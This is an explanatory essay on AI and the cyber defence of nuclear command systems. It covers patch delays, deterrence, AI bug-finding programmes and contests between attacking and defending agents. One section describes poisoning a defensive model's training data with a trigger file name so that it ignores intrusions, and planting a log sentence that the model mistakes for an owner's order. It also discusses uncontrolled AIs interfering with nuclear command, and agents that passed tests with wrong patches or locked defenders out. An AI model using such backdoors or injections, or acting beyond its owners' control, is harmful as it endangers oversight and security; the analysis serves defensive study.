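An attacker that finds and reaches a flaw may gain little from it. The flaw might let the attacker crash a display or read a maintenance schedule, but the attacker would still have to get past other barriers to cause an unauthorised launch.

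It is also unclear why an AI would want a launch. Most goals an AI might pursue require electricity, computers and, for now, people to maintain them, and a nuclear war would destroy much of all three. An AI could have stronger reasons to spy on nuclear command or interfere with it, for example if it expected a government to attack the data centres it runs on. Generous and colleagues warn that threats of retaliation might mean nothing to an AI outside human control. That would remove one reason for restraint without giving the AI a reason to attack.

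If an AI did want to cause an unauthorised launch, its chance of success would depend on whether the barriers fail separately or together. Suppose it has to pass three barriers and has a one in 100 chance of passing each. If the barriers are independent, its chance of passing all three is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose there is also a one in 1,000 chance that a single flaw opens all three, perhaps because they run the same software. The total becomes

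1/1,000 + (999/1,000 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 1/1,000

The shared flaw makes the system about 1,000 times less safe than it looked. Because nearly all the risk comes from that flaw, making every barrier ten times stronger would leave the total risk at about one in 1,000, while halving the chance of a shared flaw would halve it.

Barriers can share a supplier, a maintenance contractor, a password, a network or even a protection. If every computer ran seL4, a mistake in one of its assumptions could affect them all. Defenders can reduce this risk by having separate teams build the same function in different ways. Programmers have already done this for Lean's proof checker, writing versions in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

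Engineers often use accidental equipment failures to estimate how independent barriers are. These estimates can be misleading because a capable attacker will look for flaws that the barriers share. It may also use what it learns at one barrier to get past the next.

The number of barriers an AI must get past also depends on its aim. To stop a launch order, it has to block every route by which the order could arrive, but to start a panic, it may only need to get one false message to the right person.

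### Fraise's argument about deterrence

Thomas Fraise, a researcher who studies nuclear weapons, argues in The Conversation that nuclear deterrence is a bet that unknown vulnerabilities will stay unfound. A country deters an attack by convincing its enemies that it could retaliate, but it might be unable to if its weapons or command system contain a flaw that lets an enemy disable them. Its leaders cannot know whether such a flaw exists, so they rely on nobody else finding one first. AI that finds old flaws cheaply makes this bet riskier.

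CSIS's *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* reaches the related conclusion that the possibility of hidden flaws makes countries less certain that they could strike back. It recommends removing vulnerabilities, promising restraint and making systems better able to recover from attacks.

One reply is that hardly anyone could exploit such a flaw. Caylor, a US naval officer, argued in War on the Rocks that few countries have both the money and the motive to build a cyber weapon that could undermine confidence in nuclear weapons. This argument is less persuasive now that AI can do much of the work of building one, because a lack of money stops fewer attackers.

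A stronger reply is that deterrence does not require a flawless system. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani describe the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating strike as the central pillar of deterrence. A country can keep that ability as long as an enemy cannot be confident of disabling nearly all the country's weapons at once. The enemy also takes a risk, because it may lose its cities if the exploit fails.

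Suppose a country has eight missile submarines at sea and an enemy has an exploit with a 90% chance of disabling each one. If the submarines fail independently, the chance of disabling all eight is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43%. That leaves about a 57% chance that at least one can still fire, and one submarine can destroy many cities. The enemy cannot rehearse the attack on the real submarines, so it cannot be sure that the exploit is 90% reliable.

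This is a good answer to the claim that one undiscovered flaw ruins deterrence, but it depends on the submarines failing independently. If the exploit uses a flaw in software that all eight share, the chance that it disables all of them may be close to 90%. Generous and colleagues would address this with a greater variety of weapons that don't all share the same weaknesses, though they admit this could set off an arms race. Using different software and separate ways to send orders would provide some of the same benefit with less risk.

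The reply also assumes that leaders are cautious about using unproven exploits. In the more severe scenario of the war games run by Schneider and colleagues, most teams that had an exploit used it. An AI acting alone might not be deterred by the threat of retaliation. Fraise's bet therefore looks better against a careful government than against a reckless one or an AI that nobody controls.

### Three meanings of "kept out"

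Certainty about keeping an attacker out is possible for a small component, under stated assumptions. If a safe is correctly specified to allow only ten wrong guesses and its hardware works, nobody will get an eleventh. Even then, a thief could guess the code by luck within ten attempts. No method offers certainty about a whole nuclear command system, because no one can prove that they have listed every flaw, channel and person that matters.

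A more realistic aim is to keep an advanced AI out "at acceptable risk", with that risk stated as a probability over a set period. A one in 1,000 chance of a successful intrusion each year comes to about 5% over 50 years. If all nine nuclear states ran the same risk independently, the chance of at least one intrusion among them over that period would be about 36%. These figures are illustrative, and real ones would be very uncertain. Engineers can estimate how often a switch will fail, but AI attackers become more capable over time, so an estimate of the risk from them could be out of date within months.

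"Contained after entry" means an intruder gets into one part of the system but cannot do serious harm from there. The Little Bird's engineers achieved this by assuming an attacker would take over the camera and making sure the helicopter could fly without it. Defenders of nuclear command can make the same assumption about an office network, a supplier's update or a display.

A compromised part is hardest to contain when it is supposed to send information to the rest of the system. The hackers in the camera's compartment could still have sent false pictures. In June 1980 the faulty chip at NORAD sent false missile counts down a line meant to carry missile counts, so even a perfectly secure kernel would have let them through. The officers contained that fault by checking the satellites and radars, which did not depend on the chip.

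## AI that finds flaws and guards networks

Defensive AI is any AI that helps protect a system, from a tool that looks for flaws in code to an agent that removes intruders by itself. Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and AI companies have given some defenders their strongest models early. These models already find flaws much faster than people can repair them, and repairs are likely to take even longer to install in nuclear command systems.

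### Four jobs and who approves the results

To find a flaw, an agent reads a program and lists the places where it might mishandle data. It picks one, works out an input that should trigger the fault, and runs the program on it to see whether it crashes. Many systems combine this with fuzzing, an older method in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. A repeatable crash is good evidence of a bug, but someone still has to decide whether an attacker could use it. Anthropic (2026) passes many findings to six outside security firms, which reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and write a report for the software's maintainers. It sends others directly to the maintainers, sometimes at their request.

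To write a patch, an agent looks for the cause of the fault, changes the code and rebuilds the program. It then retries the input that caused the crash, runs the project's ordinary tests, and starts over if anything fails. Normally, the maintainers then decide whether to accept the patch, and whoever operates a computer running the software decides whether to install it. OpenAI's Codex Security tool can do most of the technical work, but according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), people still choose which findings to investigate and which changes to apply.

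An agent that looks for intruders reads records of logins, file transfers and network connections, and compares them with normal activity. It gathers evidence about anything odd and shows the most suspicious cases to an analyst, who decides whether someone has broken in. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a bank where Claude Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a thief broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

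Responding to an intruder can mean disconnecting a machine, cancelling a password or restoring a clean copy of the software. An AI agent can propose each step and wait for a person to approve it, or people can approve a list of steps in advance and let the agent take them immediately. Advance approval saves time, which matters when an intruder may need only half an hour to exploit a system. It is riskier in nuclear command, where an agent that disconnected the wrong machine could block a valid order.

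### DARPA's two contests

DARPA held its first contest for machines that find and patch flaws, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. Seven machines, none of which used a large language model, reached the final. Without human help, each machine had to patch flaws in its own copies of a set of programs while exploiting flaws in its opponents' copies. The organisers had written the programs for a small, purpose-built operating system. A machine called Mayhem won $2 million, then came last against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference.

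The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software and gave teams access to language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the August 2025 final, in which seven teams, chosen from 42, each received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help and worked through 53 challenges, some covering a whole program and others only a recent change to one.

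The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them written by hand to resemble old ones, so that a model could not just reproduce a memorised answer. A system earned up to two points for an input that proved a flaw existed and up to six for a patch. Later answers earned fewer points, and inaccurate ones reduced the score. The organisers tested each patch against the crash-causing inputs from every team, so a patch that stopped only one version of an attack could fail.

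DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68% of the planted flaws and 80% of those found). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and patched 25%. Submitting a patch took 45 minutes on average.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12. After the contest, the finalists had found another 83 by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

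DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task could be a patch, a proof that a flaw existed, a judgement on someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking these together, so $152 is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws (43 planted and 11 real) that DARPA counted as patched. One team working alone might have spent less per flaw, because the teams often repaired the same ones.

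The winner, Team Atlanta, owed much of its lead to reliability. Its system kept scoring to the end, while the second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing could discover 34 of the 63 planted flaws, and that a system that reliably applied basic methods would have finished in the top three.

They also tested how reliable automatic checks are, using two simpler agents that ran on a Claude model from early 2025. One agent wrote patches for 53 flaws that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers found that its patches for 20 of those flaws were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by limiting how many times a loop could repeat when the fault was that the loop never ended. Others changed what the program did in ways that no test covered. Among the contest systems, the share of correct patches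 ranged from 23% to 100%, depending on the team. Current models are much better at programming, but engineers still should not put a patch into a missile control centre merely because it passed its tests.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let organisations that build or maintain critical software use Mythos Preview before comparable models became widely available. About 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. By July, partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. By October, Anthropic's own search of open-source software had found about 5,500 more.

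Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that just over 9,300 patches had been released, about one for every 14 flaws found. Only 33 organisations supplied data, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

Anthropic publishes more detail about its open-source work, for which it gave these figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
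|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had released patches for about 12% of the flaws reported to them, but Anthropic does not know how many users have installed the patches. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

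Critics think even these numbers overstate the project's results. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, counted only 217 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public list of findings, which is hard to reconcile with the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. An earlier analysis for the same company, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a sample of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% of them those ratings. Exaggerated ratings matter because overworked maintainers use them to decide what to repair first.

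Organisations that own their code can fix flaws faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to their working on their own software. Military agencies may have the same advantage with programs written for them, if they hold the source code and still have people who understand it.

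OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, has two levels of access, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models with fewer restrictions, and Daybreak Red offers models specially trained to find flaws and test exploits. Some defenders complain that the limits on Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

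By June, OpenAI said its automatic checks had judged over 500,000 Codex Security findings to be fixed. People had marked about 70,000 as fixed. The larger figure may be too high, because many wrong patches passed automatic checks in the DARPA study.

Another part of Daybreak, Patch the Planet, pays security specialists to check both the flaws and the patches before maintainers see them. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that by 25 October the project had produced 1,995 findings and 679 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 466. The security company Trail of Bits, which runs the project with OpenAI, reviewed more than 130 accepted changes and found that they had caused 21 new faults. Sixteen of these stopped some function from working properly, though none broke a security protection. Fixing flaws at the risk of such faults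 may be worthwhile on a website, but in a nuclear command system a patch could break the function that delivers an order.

In November, OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to prepare patches for 948 potential flaws in the core of Linux. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) puts the cost of the search at $1.2 million and relays a report that the software's owners had already patched everything. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* mentions only that OpenAI had prepared the patches, so it is unclear how many of them Linux users can install.

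### AI agents on military networks

The US Army is building AI agents to do the work of a cyber protection team. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with about a dozen people under a colonel. It began with a few roles, such as data engineer, and by October had mapped out a full protection team of agents, including network analysts. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the agents practise in an isolated test environment before they work on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. People check the agents' work and retrain them when necessary.

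The Army decides task by task what an agent may do alone. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that "all work right now" had a human in the loop, according to MeriTalk (2026). The command intends to relax the limits gradually as the agents prove reliable. Eubank also said that no agent had exceeded its limits, but the command has not released test results that would let outsiders judge how thoroughly it has checked.

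The Army's Project Griffin would go further. The Army wants agents that detect malicious activity on its networks and respond without waiting for a person, within limits that operators set beforehand. More than 100 companies applied. The Army planned to announce two awards on 16 October to fund the response part, which Brandon Pugh, its principal cyber adviser, called "something we haven't done". People would approve the rules instead of each action, so the most important safety decision would be how they write those rules.

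Eubank and Pugh used the term "super intelligence", or "SI", when discussing these agents. The Trump administration recently adopted that term as the official name for AI of any kind. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than any human, which the Army does not claim to have. In an official document about nuclear command, "super intelligence" might therefore refer only to a program that sorts alerts.

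The United States has published little about how it uses AI to protect nuclear command networks, and other nuclear states have published even less. The Army's AI agents work on the Army's own network, while the Air Force and Navy operate the nuclear weapons and own much of the command system. Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, the commander of Air Forces Cyber, said in August that defences had to move as fast as AI attackers. ExecutiveGov reports that his plans include constant monitoring and extra protection for the most critical networks, but it does not report whether AI agents guard any nuclear networks.

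AI may already be helping to defend nuclear command indirectly. Anthropic offers a special level of access to organisations authorised to test power grids, telecommunications and other systems where a mistake could do great harm, and it vets each organisation with the US government. Nuclear command depends on some of these civilian systems.

Using AI to protect a nuclear network differs from letting AI advise on or decide a launch. An agent that looks for intruders does not need to see war plans or judge whether missiles are coming, and engineers can prevent it from composing a launch order. But an agent allowed to disconnect machines could cut off a warning display by mistake, so people reviewing the launch process need to know what the defensive agents are allowed to do.

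### Why nuclear systems wait for patches

Certification takes time because engineers have to show that the patched system still meets both halves of the always/never requirement. For example, a change that makes a receiver reject malformed messages must not make it reject a genuine order. If the patched program exchanges data with other programs, engineers may have to retest those too. They also have to confirm that the patch came from the right supplier and that nobody altered it on the way.

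Test equipment can be scarce. A software company can rent thousands of computers for an afternoon, but testing a missile control centre takes specialised hardware that can't be rented and may be decades old. Suppose a programme has one complete test rig and each patch needs it for three weeks, so it can test about 17 patches a year. If an AI finds 100 flaws whose patches need separate tests, testing them all will take nearly six years, even if the AI wrote the patches in a day. Engineers can save time by testing several patches together, but if the test fails they have to work out which patch caused the problem.

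The system also has to stay available. Operators can install a patch on one communication route while others carry messages, but this temporarily leaves fewer backups. They need a way to return to the old version, and they may postpone the work during a crisis. On an isolated network, someone has to carry the patch across the air gap.

Repairs can take months even in ordinary software. The developers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, had known about an underlying fault since 2024 but did not know how anyone could exploit it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that a researcher using an OpenAI model found a way to exploit it on 11 August 2026. The patch took another 71 days, until 21 October, because it required major changes to the core of the language.

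From January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to the software's maker, instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It is shortening the deadline because it thinks another model will probably find the same flaw soon. Anthropic will agree on a different timetable with the maker when the software is part of critical infrastructure or hard to update. But nuclear organisations also use ordinary commercial programs, and a maker working to the 30-day deadline may not know that one of its customers needs six months to update.

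### What to do with 179 days of exposure

Suppose a company releases a patch for a program that a nuclear command post uses. An attacker studies the patch and has a working exploit after one day. The command post finishes its tests and installs the patch after 180 days. The program is exposed for

180 − 1 = 179 days

If the attacker had needed 30 days to build the exploit, the exposure would still have been 150 days. Most of the exposure comes from the defenders' delay, so they gain much more from faster testing than attackers gain from faster exploits. If the command post could install the patch in 60 days, the exposure would fall to 59. Writing the patch faster would not shorten the exposure in this example, because the attacker learns of the flaw only when the patch appears.

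Exposure is not the same as a successful attack, since the attacker also has to get the exploit to the program. If the chance of this is one in 1,000 each day, the chance that it happens at least once in 179 days is

1 − 0.999<sup>179</sup> ≈ 16%

Halving the exposure would reduce this risk to about 9%. Keeping the exposure at 179 days but making the exploit ten times less likely on any given day would reduce the risk to less than 2%. The daily figure is invented, but the comparison shows why defenders should not spend all their effort on patching.

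The best measures depend on where the flaw is. If it is in a program that reads maintenance files on an isolated network, someone has to carry the exploit in, so staff can bring in only the files they urgently need and open them first on a separate machine. Engineers can switch off the faulty function if nobody uses it. They can also install a filter that rejects files with the features the exploit needs, but a filter is too risky where it might block a launch order.

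If the exploit gets through, separate network segments, constant monitoring, and backups that run different software can limit the damage. Large internet companies use similar measures for ordinary software. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Cloudflare and other security companies helped prepare protections for PHP websites before the flaws became public.

Temporary protections may have to last a long time. PHP's developers will not repair version 8.1 or older, so a website still running one of those versions will stay exposed until its owner upgrades. An old program in a nuclear command system may have no maker left to patch it. Its operators would have to write the repair themselves or keep the program isolated until they can replace it.

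## Whether a defensive AI could counter a hostile one

Defenders who cannot repair every flaw in time may want an AI that can fight off a hostile one. This can mean an AI that guards a single network by itself, within limits its owners set, as the Army hopes Project Griffin's agents will. It can also mean a general defensive AI that looks for hostile AIs anywhere in the world and stops them before they reach their targets.

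An AI that guards a single network needs permission only from the network's owner, and engineers can give it a map of the network, passwords and a list of forbidden actions. A general defender would have to work on computers that belong to other companies and governments, either with their permission or by breaking in. National projects fall between the two. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on access to advanced AI, cites an AI "cyber shield" that Britain's cyber agency unveiled in July 2026 to counter attacks at machine speed.

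### Good AI against bad AI

The best-known advocate of using good AIs to defend against bad ones is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. In January 2024 he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which let anyone download its most powerful language models. He told TIME that open development would keep well-meaning people ahead of criminals, and "then it's my good AI against your bad AI". He said that if someone built an AI to dominate others, "smarter, good AIs" would take it down, just as police and armies deal with dangerous people.

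The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which good AIs would not have if anyone could download a powerful model. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly. A society can evidently survive without a complete monopoly on force. But police mostly arrive after a crime, and a society recovers from a murder much more easily than from a nuclear war. A general defensive AI would therefore have to stop nearly every serious attack before it succeeded.

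In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, accepted that a large and diverse set of safe AIs could help defend against dangerous ones, but he "would not trust this alone to be a silver bullet protection". His main worry was that someone would discover a better algorithm and suddenly produce an AI far ahead of all the others. If that AI were hostile, every defending AI would be weaker than it.

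LeCun expects slower progress, saying that at the very best, researchers might be on a good path to human-level intelligence within five years but will not have reached it (quoted in Brown University, 2026). Even if he is right, an AI does not have to match people at everything to break into their networks.

Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) makes three objections to the claim that good AIs would win because most people are good. An owner's good intentions do not guarantee that an AI will behave well. A few hostile AIs might defeat many good ones if attacking is easier than defending, and Bengio asks readers to "think about lethal first strikes". The attacker could also choose a weapon that is especially hard to defend against, such as a germ developed in secret. Similarly, an AI trying to cause a nuclear crisis could deceive a president's advisers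 instead of attacking a well-guarded launch network.

LeCun and Bengio both worry about who would control very powerful AI. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, LeCun called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". Bengio's *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) lists concentrated power as one of three catastrophic risks, along with chaos caused by weak actors and AIs that nobody controls. A general defender strong enough to stop any other AI would give its owner this kind of power. Many weaker defenders would avoid that problem but might fail to stop the strongest attacker.

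For a defensive AI to reliably beat a hostile one, four things must be true. The defender must be at least as capable as the attacker, and defence must be able to win when the two sides are equally capable. The defender must also reliably stay on our side, and it must act in time without doing serious harm itself.

### The defender's head start

AI companies can put defenders ahead by letting them use a new model first. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, measured the effect of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview. Mosk compared 13 large American organisations in the programme with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic bars from using its models.

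Compared with the excluded firms, firms in the programme more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points from 1.4%, or about two thirds.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit halves if disclosures double and the number exploited stays the same. Mosk found that the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the firms seem to have removed many flaws that attackers were not using and might never have found. Keeping that number steady could still be an achievement, because attackers' tools were improving during the same months. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the patches.

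A head start may not last long. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and on 30 April AISI published results in which another developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview (*Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, 2026). The size of the lead depends on the task. In a US government test of exploit-building cited by Mosk, Mythos Preview still beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 57.2 to 40.7. But even a lead of a few months is of limited use to a nuclear command post that needs six months to install a patch.

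Not every nuclear state can get such a lead. Russia and China have to rely on models from other developers, including Chinese ones. Britain and France are American allies, but *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that countries can lose access to advanced AI even as it becomes part of their national defence. If only one side's nuclear forces had the best defensive AI, its rival might also become more afraid of a first strike, because the same model could probably find flaws in the rival's systems.

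A defender has an advantage inside its own network even without the newest model. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) points out that defenders can install as many powerful computers as they can afford. An intruder has to run a small model on the victim's machines or exchange data with a larger one outside, and either could reveal the intrusion. The defender may therefore be more capable during an attack even if the attacker has a better model in a distant data centre. A general defender would lose this advantage on computers that its owner does not control.

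### The offence–defence balance

The offence–defence balance is the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of preventing one. Suppose each attempt costs $10 and one in 1,000 succeeds, so a successful attack costs about $10,000. A defence that cuts the success rate to one in 100,000 raises that cost to about $1 million. That would deter most criminals, but a government that wanted to disable a rival's missiles would pay it.

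*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that cheap attempts also make unskilled attackers dangerous, because they can fail many times and keep trying. It concludes that defenders need their own hacking agents to find the weaknesses first. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools for finding flaws may also help attackers.

Lohn collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that attackers do. Several of the defensive arguments rest on defenders' control of their own networks. Defenders decide which machines to connect and what each may do. They can watch everything that enters the network, slow down suspicious activity, and refuse to offer a function that is too risky, such as control of nuclear weapons over the internet. But defenders do not always know their own networks best. Rob Joyce,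 then head of the National Security Agency's hacking team, said in 2016 that the team took the time to know a network "better than the people who designed it".

An attacker, on the other hand, may need only one opening. Lohn imagines a superior defensive AI that blocks a million possible ways in and an inferior attacker that thinks of only a thousand. The attacker still gets in if one of its thousand is missing from the defender's million. Suppose each of the attacker's ideas has an independent 99.9% chance of being on the defender's list. The chance that the defender has blocked all of them is

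0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 37%

so the attacker has a 63% chance of finding a gap.

The defender's position is better than the attacker's 63% chance of finding a gap suggests. If the defending AI is superior and thinks of everything the attacking AI does, there is no gap to find. If the attack has three stages and needs a new gap for each, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 25% (0.63<sup>3</sup>). The attacker may also have to try hundreds of blocked routes before it reaches the open one, and each failure could expose the attack.

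Garfinkel and Dafoe (2021), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled what happens as both sides invest more and found that this tends to favour attackers at first and defenders later. In a land war, for example, when both armies are small, the defender can't cover all of a long border, and the invader can slip through a gap. As the armies grow, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to cover the whole border. In their model of software, defenders who search hard enough find nearly all the flaws an attacker could use.

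A simple calculation shows the pattern. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attacker and defender search for them independently with equal skill. Each finds any particular flaw with probability *x*, and the defender immediately repairs what it finds. The attacker can use a flaw that it has found and the defender has missed, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*). The chance of at least one such opening is

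1 − (1 − *x*(1 − *x*))<sup>10</sup>

Suppose a system has ten flaws, and an attacking AI and a defending AI search for them independently with the same chance of finding each one. If that chance is 1%, the attacker has about a 9% chance of finding at least one flaw the defender missed. This rises to 94% when each side has a 50% chance of finding each flaw, and falls back to 9% when each has a 99% chance. Improving both AIs equally therefore helps the attacker up to the 50% point and the defender beyond it.

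This result doesn't hold for nuclear systems because they are patched slowly. If both sides find 99% of the flaws but the defender has repaired only half of those it found, the attacker has a more than 99% chance of finding an opening. The calculation also assumes that the program never changes, and it leaves out air gaps and other barriers.

Lohn notes that cyberattacks often take a long time to prepare, which gives defenders some warning. If AI cuts the preparation from months to days, a government could decide on an attack during a crisis and still have it ready in time. Lohn finds no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders, because it helps attackers in some ways and defenders in others.

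### Contests between AI attackers and defenders

Researchers have begun to test this question by making AIs compete. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each, in which both teams used Claude Sonnet 4. The teams had identical machines with vulnerabilities, and each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the other team's.

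Over 46 attempts, one for each team in each match, the attackers got in 13 times (28.3%). The defenders patched at least one flaw more often, in 25 attempts (54.3%). But they kept every service fully available in only 11 of those (23.9% of all attempts), and also avoided an intrusion in only seven (15.2%). Some agents broke parts of the machine that had nothing wrong with them.

The 28.3% and 15.2% figures are not opposite outcomes of the same contest, so they do not show that the attackers won. The attackers failed to get in 33 times, often in matches where neither side achieved much, and 12 of the 23 matches were draws. People also had to step in when agents lost their way. The most important result for nuclear command is how often a defender repaired a flaw but failed to keep the system working.

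Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, used a better model, Claude Opus 4.6, and simulated networks of six and 30 machines. The attacker had an hour to capture pieces of data that the organisers had planted. The researchers tried three defences, with Opus 4.6 on both sides:

| Defence | Captured, six machines | Captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
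| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding a single machine hardly helped, because the attacker went through others with the same flaw. Guarding them all stopped the attacker completely, and a single agent could do it for less than $3.

But on the 30-machine network, the successful defenders blocked incoming connections so thoroughly that nobody could reach the servers. An agent guarding a single machine locked itself out. The scoring did not penalise this, but a command post that cut itself off would have achieved the attacker's goal. The networks also had mistakes that were easy to fix, such as default passwords.

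The researchers then used two more realistic networks from a company that runs military exercises. The defender had a 30-minute head start, a map and the passwords. In a military intelligence exercise, it kept the attacker out of all 16 machines, which the attacker had captured when there was no defender. On a business network, it reduced the number of captured machines by 45% and made the attacker take three times as long.

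A smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers matched Opus 4.6 as a defender on the six- and 30-machine networks. This is encouraging for classified networks, which cannot send their data to an AI company. The smaller model did much worse on the business network. It detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but failed to change the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence.

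### Fooling or corrupting the defender

LeCun thinks engineers can keep AI on our side by building its objectives into it. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that such a system "cannot produce an output that does not abide by the guardrails", and compared writing the guardrails to writing laws. Bengio draws the opposite lesson from laws, because lawyers keep finding loopholes in them. A defensive AI told to stop intruders without disrupting the network might work well until the two instructions conflicted, and then interpret them in a way nobody intended.

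Methods for checking whether an AI is loyal are still imperfect, and even an AI that starts out loyal can come under an attacker's influence.

An attacker could sabotage a defensive AI by corrupting the data it learns from. For example, if engineers train a model on old network records that people have labelled harmless or hostile, a saboteur could add records of intrusions that all contain the same unusual file name and label them harmless. The model may then learn to ignore any activity involving that name. It would still pass ordinary tests, because the name never appears in them. This sabotage is harder to find than Gosler's flaws, which were somewhere in the code, because what a trained model has learned is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program.

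An attacker can also fool a properly trained AI with misleading inputs. An intruder might make its activity resemble routine maintenance, or leave a sentence in a log that the AI mistakes for an order from its owner. Lohn warns that attackers can make AI models detect things that are not there, as well as miss real ones. In the past, more advanced models have generally been harder to secure, because they accept more complicated inputs, which give attackers more ways to deceive them.

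Models of one family share a developer and much of their training data, so they are likely to share weaknesses. If every missile base relied on the same model, a trick that worked at one base would probably work at all of them. An attacker with a copy of the model could develop the trick in private. Lohn suggests telling each copy to use different methods, but this will not help if all the copies misread the same input. Using models from different developers is safer, though it means trusting more suppliers.

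A defensive AI is also worth stealing. Lohn points out that a model trained on large amounts of classified material would be much easier to steal than all the separate documents. A defensive model trained on the design of a nuclear command system could give a spy knowledge of that design, which attackers now lack.

In work for the British Foreign Office, RAND found that people may struggle to distinguish an attack on military AI from an ordinary malfunction. It also warned that such attacks could favour offence over defence.

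In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. It would monitor AI agents and act as a guardrail for them. Without goals, it should have no reason to betray its owners. But an intruder could still deceive it, and a person or another machine would have to act on its warnings.

### A thousand false alarms a day

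Suppose a defensive AI checks a million events on a network every day, such as logins and file transfers, and one of them is hostile. The AI always recognises the hostile event but also raises a false alarm for 0.1% of the harmless ones. That makes

999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

false alarms a day. Any particular alarm has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being real, although the AI is right about 99.9% of events.

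If an analyst needs ten minutes to check an alarm, checking about 1,000 alarms a day takes 167 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people. A second AI could reduce the load. If it wrongly confirmed only 0.1% of the first one's false alarms, about one a day would remain, and an alarm that passed both checks would have about a 50% chance of being real. This works only if the second AI makes different mistakes from the first, which is less likely if both come from the same model family.

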